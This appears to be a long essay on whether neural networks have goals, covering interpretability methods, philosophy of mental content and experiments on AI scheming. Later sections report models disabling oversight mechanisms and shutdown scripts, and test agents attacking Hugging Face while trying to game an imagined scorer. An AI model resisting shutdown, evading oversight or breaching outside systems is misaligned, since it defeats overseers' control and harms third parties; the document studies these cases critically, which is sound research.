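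Geiger and colleagues also discuss recoding a system into new variables. One of their circuits takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs whether the two results agree. A second circuit also checks the first pair, but computes its output directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for whether the last pair matches, but we can calculate one, because the last pair matches exactly when the result of the first check agrees with the output. This recoding turns the second circuit into the first, so whether the second circuit checks both pairs depends on which recodings we allow.

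### Matching any network to any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow every reversible recoding of a layer, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, and passes all the interchange interventions. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would lead to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

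Roughly, the proof works because the internal state identifies the input. A complicated enough recoding can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select an internal state that makes the network produce that output. The recoding then performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

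They also tried to learn such recodings from examples. Their first task was the one with two pairs, but with each of the four items now a list of four numbers. A linear recoding, which can only rotate or reflect the space of internal states, located the two checks well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. A nonlinear recoding was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex recodings scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which begins by storing the first item, every recoding they tried scored about 50%. They think a larger recoding network might have found this algorithm.

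The second task used the Pythia family of language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm records whether the giver was the first or second person named, and outputs the other name. Only the two largest models tested learned this task. Yet a nonlinear recoding matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

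### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

The problem arises even without elaborate recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to list its possible circuits. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and had two middle layers of three units each. Several procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

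They removed parts of the network in every combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 readings consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network so that every interchange intervention succeeded.

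When Méloux and colleagues increased the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer readings, though the decline stopped at about four gates. The researchers couldn't list all the circuits in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

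These totals overstate the disagreement. A network with redundant parts will contain many working circuits, and they can all be real. The different readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same units. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

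### Restricting the recodings

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple recodings. The Pythia results give this some support. A complex recoding scored almost perfectly on the largest model throughout its training, but a linear one did so only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear result, but said they couldn't justify this formally. Linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear recoding would miss.

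Linear recodings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (+1). Nothing in the model uses this unit. Elsewhere, the model has a signal that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, say −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". A linear recoding can combine the two into one feature. If an experimenter copies this feature from one singular sentence into another, the arithmetic comes out as:

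new verb signal = old verb signal + (gender in the first sentence − gender in the second) ÷ 2

Copying from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" gives −0.5 + (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = +0.5, so the model writes "are". It looks as if the model makes verbs plural after women. In this simple case, we can see the mistake by running the unaltered model, which writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But the same paper reports such features in trained models too, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

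Another remedy is to require that a match also hold on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues learned the recoding on one set of names and tested it on different names, the score was low. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which recodings to accept. Testing on new cases is better than relying on simplicity alone, because a recoding that does the task itself, in place of the network, will often fail on them.

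Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They think a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its "ur-explanation", and that a researcher's explanation is faithful if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This excludes explanations that only reproduce the outputs. But comparing a step such as "a + b" with a long list of activations requires translating one into the other, so researchers still have to decide which translations to allow.

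Some causal claims, such as "Switching off these 20 units removes most of the curtains," are true or false whatever anyone thinks the units represent. But the claim that the units stand for curtains, or that a channel stores a plan, has a definite meaning only once the researcher has said which ways of translating the network's activity into those terms count, and on which inputs the translation has to hold. So a critic who rejects goal talk just because it depends on a choice of description must also give up much of the causal-role talk that was meant to replace it.

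### Anchoring internal findings in behaviour

In their 2026 draft *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that internal findings are too fragile to support claims about beliefs, desires or intentions unless behaviour in many settings backs them up. For example, probes trained on Othello-GPT give very different results depending on whether researchers classify the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A researcher who looks only for the categories she expects may miss the ones the network uses.

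A second difficulty is that different mental states can look alike from inside. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. What people accept in this way changes with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. Finding a state corresponding to "true" in a language model with a probe doesn't establish whether that state is belief or acceptance. To distinguish them, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the model does.

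Friedman and Duede also question the evidence that language models lack commitment. Williams noted that after a model settles on one rhyme, such as "hat", an alternative such as "cat" still influences the line. He took this as a sign that the model is not committed as a person would be. But people also plan with a fallback in mind. Someone who intends to eat at one restaurant may choose it partly because there is another next door. The influence of "cat" could therefore reflect either a lack of commitment or a sensible backup plan, and examining the two states in isolation won't show which.

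Friedman and Duede take their model for better research from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this using electrical signals that covered the fish's whole body. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced small local ones. They then tried local signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

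They are right that the same internal finding can fit several mental states, but the block-building experiments showed that the same behaviour can too. They also acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. In that case, more observation could make the behavioural evidence more misleading, and an internal finding might be the only warning. Internal and behavioural evidence are most useful when they rule out different explanations.

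### Fodor's frog

Goals can be underdetermined even when nobody disputes how the mechanism works. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope discuss Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots will snap at the same things and eat the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. He insisted there had to be a fact about what the frog was snapping at, and he eventually attacked the theory of natural selection because it couldn't supply one.

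Most people would rather give up the fact about the frog. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, say Fodor's mistake was to assume an inner goal with perfectly definite content. They argue that real representations are always fuzzy because they are human abstractions from regularities in behaviour. On this view, evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, not minds that aim at exactly the right thing.

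This answer is convincing about exact contents, but evidence can still rule out some descriptions of a fuzzy goal. If the frog also snaps at black pellets thrown by an experimenter, it isn't aiming at flies in particular, even if many other candidates remain. Belrose and Pope mention in a footnote that Rosenberg denies that mental states are about anything, which goes further than fuzziness requires.

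### Fixing the goal by its history

Some philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan, look for the content in the history of the mechanism. On this approach, the frog's state is about flies if frogs still have such states because past ones helped them catch flies. Flies and black dots occurred together, but frogs survived because of the flies' nutrients, not their colour. Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for their size.

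This answers Fodor's claim that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. It doesn't fully settle the content, because a chain of causes contributed to the frog's survival. A small dark thing moved, and the frog snapped, swallowed a fly, digested it and lived to breed. Millikan's account favours something like "food". Karen Neander's favours "small, dark, moving thing", because detecting such things is the function of the frog's visual system. Without a rule for choosing among the causes, the history of selection only narrows the list of candidates.

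Gradient descent gives a network roughly the kind of history that its parts need in order to have functions. Larry Wright's account of function, which explains why hearts are for pumping blood, doesn't require breeding or a population. Training changes weights because of their effect on the loss, so many features of a trained network are there because of what they do. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams concludes that function vectors and states like the one for "rabbit" plausibly have functions of this sort in some language models.

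The analogy with evolution is imperfect. Natural selection keeps variants that have already done well, while gradient descent calculates which small change would do slightly better. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, since the program acts before it receives a reward. Some features of the network may also be left over from its random starting weights, or be side effects of useful changes. A state that helped a language model to predict text need not have the function of steering what it writes.

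### What training selected the CoinRun policy for

The training history in CoinRun looks clearer than the frog's evolutionary history. The game awarded points for touching the coin and never for touching the wall. By the standard of Sober's toy, training selected the policy for getting coins, and going right was only how it got them. On an account like Millikan's, a state that steers the policy towards the right-hand edge would be about the coin, or perhaps the reward that followed. On an account like Neander's, the state would be about what it responds to, which seems to be the end of the level.

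If the state is about the coin, the policy makes a mistake when it runs past one, just as a frog does when it swallows a pellet. This view isn't absurd, since the training history explains why the policy tends to go right at all. But predictions based on that history would have been wrong about the policy's moves on the test levels. To predict those moves, we need to know what the state responds to now.

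The historical account also has trouble with copies that have no history of selection. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained policy. Both networks would play every level identically, but on the historical account only the trained one would have a goal. Belrose and Pope reject differences in goals that make no difference to behaviour in any possible situation. That seems right for someone who has a file of weights and wants to know what it will do.

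Looking inside the policy wouldn't separate the coin from the edge either if we used only the training levels, because "where the coin is" and "where the level ends" have the same value in all of them. Replacing an internal state from one training level with one from another changes both values together, so the result fits both descriptions. If the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' proof hold for the policy, we could match it on those levels both with an algorithm that looks for the coin and with one that looks for the edge. The test levels rule out the coin algorithm, because its moves there differ from the policy's, and no recoding can match a network with an algorithm whose ordinary outputs differ from the network's.

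Even when the evidence fits several goals, training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay makes this point about the result that putting the coin in random places in a small share of levels was enough to teach the policy to seek it. An enormous number of strange rules would have fitted those levels equally well, but the policy learned to seek the coin, presumably because gradient descent favours simpler rules.

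### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

An argument by the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) suggests that researchers would still have a use for the word "goal" even if they knew the full causal structure of a network, including what would happen after every possible intervention. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo thinks that its being red is the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be proportionate to its effect, which means that it includes what was needed and leaves out what wasn't.

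Like the shade of scarlet, the numbers inside the Sokoban network at one moment were enough to produce the next move, but most of them could have been slightly different without changing that move. The description "It is taking this box to that target" leaves out those details and keeps what mattered. Geiger and colleagues similarly hold that explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it and saying what would have happened if things had been different.

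Proportionality doesn't always favour goals. If Sophie ignored crimson triangles, "scarlet" would be the proportionate cause. In Sokoban, the proportionate cause depends on what we want to explain. The stored route explains a particular push better than the goal of filling the targets does, because with a different route the network would have made a different push while having the same goal. The goal better explains why the boxes end up on the targets whichever route the network takes.

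### One goal, many mechanisms

A goal can also describe what very different mechanisms have in common. A programmer could write a conventional Sokoban solver that tries sequences of moves until one works. It would have no channels or weights, but it would put the boxes on the targets, and if a wall blocked one route it would find another. A description of the network's channels gives no information about the solver. The 45,543 readings of the XOR network are a simpler case. They differ on every intermediate step, but in all of them the output is 1 when the two inputs are different.

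Jaegwon Kim raised a doubt about generalisations of this kind. "Jade" names two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a geologist who tests only jadeite has little reason to expect the results to hold for nephrite. Likewise, the discovery that the Sokoban network can find a second route doesn't show that a CoinRun policy can. If finding another route is part of what we mean by having a goal, as in the four goal tests, then we have to check that each system can do it before we say the system has a goal. If it isn't, we can't expect a system to find another route just because we say it has a goal.

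### Savings in description

A reductionist can accept all of this and still deny that goals add anything. Someone who knew every weight in the Sokoban network could run it on a level with a new wall and find out what it does. On this view, attributing a goal to the network only saves calculation, as it did for the human in Dennett's story of the Martians. For a network, though, we can do the Martian's calculation.

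Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of understanding shows why the saving matters. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how the hardware carries it out. They say we know essentially everything about neural networks at the lowest level and still don't understand them. They also say a short description isn't necessarily an explanation, since nobody understands a document better after compressing it into a zip file. A good explanation has to be short in a way that lets people work out what would happen in new cases.

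If the full causal structure includes what the network would do in every possible situation, the reductionist is right that a goal isn't an additional fact. But this doesn't make the goal unreal or its attribution optional. In chess, the positions of the pieces determine whether White can force mate in four moves, yet someone can list every position correctly and miss the mate. "White has mate in four" is true, informative and easy to get wrong, although it reports no fact beyond the position. A claim that a network has a goal can likewise be true and informative without reporting a fact beyond the causal structure.

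### Where the two sides expect different results

Two people with complete knowledge of a network would make the same predictions even if only one of them believed it had goals, because both could run it. They would still disagree about whether "goal" names a cause or only summarises one, and no experiment will settle that. In practice, researchers know only part of the causal structure, so the two views lead to different predictions about the rest.

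Someone who thinks a network has a goal will expect it to reach the same end when the usual route is blocked, even in situations unlike those in training, while someone who thinks it has a collection of heuristics will expect it to fail wherever they don't apply. The evidence from the Sokoban network partly supports both views. The network found the longer solution when experimenters interfered with the shorter one, as we would expect if it had a goal. But researchers had to strengthen the weights that extend its routes before it could solve a much larger level. Someone who knew only that its goal was to get the boxes onto the targets wouldn't have known that it needed this change, or how to make it.

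Further training could provide a sharper test. Suppose researchers take a CoinRun policy that reliably goes to coins wherever they are. They train it further only on levels with a desert background, where touching a coin now lowers the score, and then test it on levels with other backgrounds. If one internal state makes the policy seek coins everywhere, the policy should probably start avoiding them everywhere. If the policy has separate heuristics for different backgrounds, it should avoid coins in the desert and keep collecting them elsewhere.

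Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what each result would show, because a reductionist could describe the first result as one broad heuristic and a believer in goals could describe the second as several narrow goals. The researchers would also have to check that the policy could still detect coins. If the extra training had only stopped it from detecting them, it would ignore coins against every background, whether or not it had ever had a single goal.

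## Intuitions from human self-knowledge in claims about models

The prediction that a policy with a single inner goal will start avoiding coins everywhere relies partly on what wanting is like for people. A person who wants coffee doesn't usually stop wanting it when the wallpaper changes. Such intuitions can usefully suggest experiments, but when they replace experiments, people who use the word "goal" end up assuming things about a network that nobody has tested.

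### How a name adds untested properties

The mistake has three steps, which the Sokoban network can illustrate:

1. Researchers find channels that store the moves the network is going to make, and call what is stored there a plan.
2. A reader remembers what it is like to have a plan.
3. The reader assumes that the network has whatever else goes with a plan in a person. It has a single purpose, it is determined to carry the plan out, and it is aware of having it.

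The experiments support the first step because they showed that the stored routes control the network's moves and persist from one move to the next. None of the experiments tested for awareness, and Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the network, doubts that it is a single coherent agent. The researchers could have written "stored routes" throughout without changing their results, and fewer readers would have taken the third step.

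*Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Their judgments seemed to depend less on the chatbot's statements of empathy than on behaviour such as gradually changing its tone or asking an unprompted question.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott's advice was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that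 it implemented part of understanding. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

A satirical essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, applies this advice to modern AI. It refers to neural networks by the long name in its title and to reinforcement learning as "success-antecedent computation boosting". The narrator remarks that "training" is only a suggestive name, which makes people think of a wild animal that might turn on its trainer. "Reward" in the REINFORCE equation is a number that scales the change to the weights, but the word likewise suggests something the network would be pleased to get.

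Belrose and Pope make a similar accusation about inner goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they write that goal realism relies on "a trick of language". Someone calls part of a system an objective, and readers then imagine the system wanting something. The hospital planner has an objective in this sense, but it only picks the lowest number from a list, which gives us no reason to think it wants anything.

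This explains why inner goals can seem more plausible than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't show that networks lack them. Carlsmith's argument that varied tasks favour general-purpose systems, for instance, doesn't depend on the word "objective". Suggestive names can also be harmless. The term "computer memory" doesn't lead people to expect human-like recollection, because we know what computer memory does independently of its name. We mostly lack that kind of knowledge about large language models, so names influence people's expectations of them much more.

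### How well people know their own motives

The third step also assumes that the reader is right about how wanting and planning work in people. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they did something.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause, even when they think they are simply remembering.

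Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. In three trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended the photograph they had been given, sometimes by mentioning features that only that one had. One participant gave the woman's earrings as a reason, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

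The people in these experiments cared little about the choices they made, and the results don't show that people lack intentions. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own plans than observers do. A woman who intends to be in Leeds on Friday knows that she does, even if she is wrong about why she agreed to go. But the findings do give us less reason to infer how motives work from how our own motives seem to us. And because people also give false explanations of their choices, a language model's false explanation of its own answer doesn't by itself make it unlike a person.

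### Talking apes and scheming models

Words for mental states matter most in claims that current models scheme. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, take scheming to mean "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She might have invented a phrase, or she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Her trainers had raised her like a child, and researchers noted down impressive moments without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who at first believed that apes could learn language, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting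 him to make the right signs. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim asked repeatedly for an orange. He may simply have kept signing until somebody gave him one.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming also rely too heavily on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, and lack a clear statement of what would count against the hypothesis. In one study, researchers gave a model a goal in the prompt, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve "YOUR goal at all costs". When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers wrote that such transcripts make it clear that models "understand that they are scheming". But the goal and the emphasis on it came from the prompt, so the model may simply have followed a badly written instruction.

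Defenders of these studies can reply that a model which disables oversight is dangerous wherever it got its goal, and they are right that one genuine transcript is enough to prove that a model can do this. But a single transcript is poor evidence of a model's tendency to do it when nobody has told it to. Summerfield and colleagues call this tendency propensity and distinguish it from capability. They don't dismiss the possibility of scheming, and they say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

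The case for controls is even stronger with language models than with apes. Researchers can run a model a thousand times in an afternoon, changing one instruction each time, which Terrace could not do when raising the chimpanzee Nim. They therefore have less excuse for leaving controls out.

### One answer, several motives

Even with good controls, it can be hard to say what a model believes or wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable examples for testing a lie detector for language models. These would need to be cases in which a model was definitely trying to cause a false belief for some purpose.

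They start with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it has probably learned a habit.

In one test, a user told Google's language model Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help him build a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie. But it frequently added that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt his plan, which someone trying to deceive him would be unlikely to reveal. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably combining a refusal with the single-letter instruction. They admit it is also possible that Gemma "wanted"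 to deceive him but couldn't suppress its habit of adding disclaimers.

In another test, the prompt cast the model as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a novelist might describe a character. The researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer models mostly rated them implausible. If Gemini was writing fiction, it was not lying, just as the alien actress is not lying when she speaks her lines.

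Smith and colleagues explain the general difficulty in terms of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. An animal usually wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer a good deal about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two fit the same answer.

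They add that people's beliefs can be as vague as the wish for cheese. If a man says he left his keycard at home, several more precise descriptions of his belief may fit equally well, such as that it is in the bedroom or on the bed. This vagueness is harmless because the descriptions barely differ in what they predict. The difference between lying to the president and writing a story about it matters more because those descriptions predict different behavior. For example, a model that was writing a story should stop when the user says the story is over.

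Chatbots also lack a clear distinction between speaking and acting. If a man says the safe is empty and then goes to get money from it, his action shows what he believed. If a chatbot says one thing and later the opposite, both statements are only text, and it is unclear which we should take as its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that operate software, because their actions can contradict their words.

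### Did Gemini resist being switched off?

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The obvious explanation in mental terms was that the models wanted to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this explanation by changing the situation.

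They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a command repeatedly, which gave it one maths problem at a time, and to submit all its answers at the end. After the third problem, a message said that running the command again would shut the machine down. If Gemini complied, it could not submit its answers. The researchers counted it as complying only if its very next action was to run the command. They generated 1,000 episodes for each version:

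| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message during the task, without advance instructions | 7% |
| Gemini told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Gemini told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and Gemini told that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

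In many of the other 93% of episodes, Gemini didn't sabotage the shutdown but tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the files involved. In the second version, it sometimes tried to rename a file or remove the shutdown script's permission to run.

We would expect the pattern in the table if Gemini tended to finish its task unless clearly told otherwise. Its written reasoning is consistent with this. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. If it had a strong desire to survive, we would also expect it to resist in the fourth version, where the threat was greatest, and in the last one, where finishing the task could not be its reason, but it resisted in neither.

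The result still does not rule out a desire to survive. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Gemini may also not have believed the threat. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply after the advance warning, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Someone who thinks he is solving a puzzle has no reason to fear for his life, so the fourth version is weaker evidence than it seems. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival is possible, and says the experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

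Rajamanoharan and Nanda blame ambiguous instructions. Their clearer wording also produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each. But ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation. Palisade Research tried an instruction that a person would not find ambiguous, which said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script anyway. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed a great deal, and they obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. A tendency to finish the task, whose strength depends on the model and the wording, fits these results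 better than ambiguity alone or a desire to survive.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind study objected that this should not reassure anyone. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a system that reasons well will tend to discover this, and an explicit instruction in one prompt prevents it only in that case. A researcher from the study replied that the results show only a narrow version of this, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, and don't show a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself whenever it can. The commenter answered that the narrow version had worried people all along.

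Both seem to be right, because the experiment is evidence against survival as an end, while the commenter is worried about survival as a means. Staying switched on can control a system's behavior for a while without being the goal it is pursuing, as the route does in Sokoban.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told each agent to extract a secret piece of text from a program by using one specified weakness, which was impossible for many of the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the automated scorer worked, and not by stealing the answers.

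The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. They had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would read their work records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by a method other than the intended one. OpenAI apparently used no such scorer. The attack grew out of the agents' projects for fooling this imagined scorer, and they hoped that data from other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

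This resembles the test that Ward and colleagues proposed for intention. The agents continued the attack although they were certain to have the flags anyway, so getting the flags was not their reason. They might still have been looking for legitimate solutions, but many were already confident that their task had none. A more direct test would be to tell some agents that the scorer checked only the flag and see whether they submitted it and stopped. The investigators could not try this because they could not run the main model involved.

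Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Human readers make a similar mistake when they imagine themselves in a model's place. An analyst who does this is likely to repeat the agent's own account of its motives, so the reliability of such accounts matters.

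### What models report about themselves

Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as what another person had supposedly chosen. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of these cases. Some people took this as a sign that the models were hiding their real reasoning. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right never mentioned position either, but people don't conclude that they were hiding their reasons. Leaving out a cause is evidence of deception only if something in the system registers that cause and keeps it out of the explanation.

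The 2025 Anthropic research that found the "rabbit" state also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two processes at once. One estimated the size of the total, and the other calculated that its last digit was 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model produced an explanation that described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model's training data contained many such explanations. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the model gave a plausible account of how someone would get that result.

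Other experiments suggest that a model's reports sometimes do depend on the internal state they describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's internal state while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In the clearest cases, it reported the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

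A second experiment of Lindsey's closely resembles the one with the photographs. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal state at an earlier point in the conversation, Claude tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for choosing it, though it had never made that choice. So Claude's answer about what it had intended depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on the text.

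A model's statement about its goals has some value as evidence, but it is good evidence only if someone has shown that changing the goal changes the statement. Lindsey did something like this for single concepts and succeeded one time in five. A concept such as capital letters is much simpler than a goal that lasts for days and affects thousands of actions. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, then, what they did with flags they already had is better evidence of motive than the reasons they wrote down.

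### The two motives as causal roles

The claim about Gemini is easy to restate without motives. When a shutdown message arrives before Gemini has submitted its answers, Gemini usually doesn't comply at once if its instructions don't mention a shutdown, and usually complies if its instructions are to allow one. In the tests, it always complied if the instructions gave the shutdown priority, or if the message arrived after it had submitted its answers. This version includes everything the experimenters tested and doesn't suggest that Gemini minds being switched off.

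The rewritten version leaves out what Gemini's various actions have in common. Saving results, submitting early and renaming a file seem unrelated unless they are described as ways of finishing the task. That description also suggests what Gemini might do in untried situations, such as when the disk is full or a password has expired. These predictions may be false, and a defender of causal-role talk would want them listed as untested. But someone who had only the rewritten version would have no particular reason to test them.

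The claim about the Hugging Face attack is harder to rewrite. One version is that agents were more likely to join the attack if they represented the scorer as reading their records. The evidence is weak on this point, because nobody changed that representation to see whether the agents behaved differently. This version also has to mention what the agents represented, because the real scorer didn't read the records. An account of passwords, servers and messages could cover every step of the attack without explaining why agents that had the right answers kept looking. That explanation depends on a state that represented something false, and such a state already has much of what people mean by a belief.

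The words "motivated by" suggest that each agent had one settled purpose, which the investigators did not establish. The agents may have joined for different reasons. Wijk and colleagues also mention a general inclination to help other agents, and note that an agent may have taken requests from others as instructions.

### What refusing mental words can hide

Researchers could respond to these difficulties by giving up mental words altogether. Smith and colleagues think this might work for some purposes. Researchers could measure how often a model's statements are false, or whether it behaves differently when it is obviously being tested, without deciding what it believes. But they could no longer study strategic deception, because it is defined by what the deceiver believes and is trying to achieve.

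Suppose two models both understate their abilities in a safety test. One does so out of a habit triggered by certain phrases, while the other would find a new way to hide its abilities if the testers changed the questions. Their false statements in the first test might be identical. Removing the trigger phrases would fix only the first model, and a researcher who refused to ask what the second was aiming at might never design a test that distinguishes them.

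Neutral words can mislead as well. A commenter on *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* objected that its vocabulary leaves out the structure researchers have found inside language models, such as representations of grammar and models of the world. "Function approximator" is accurate, but it applies equally to a straight line fitted to data points. Anyone who expects a language model to be as simple as that line because the term covers both is also treating a name as evidence.

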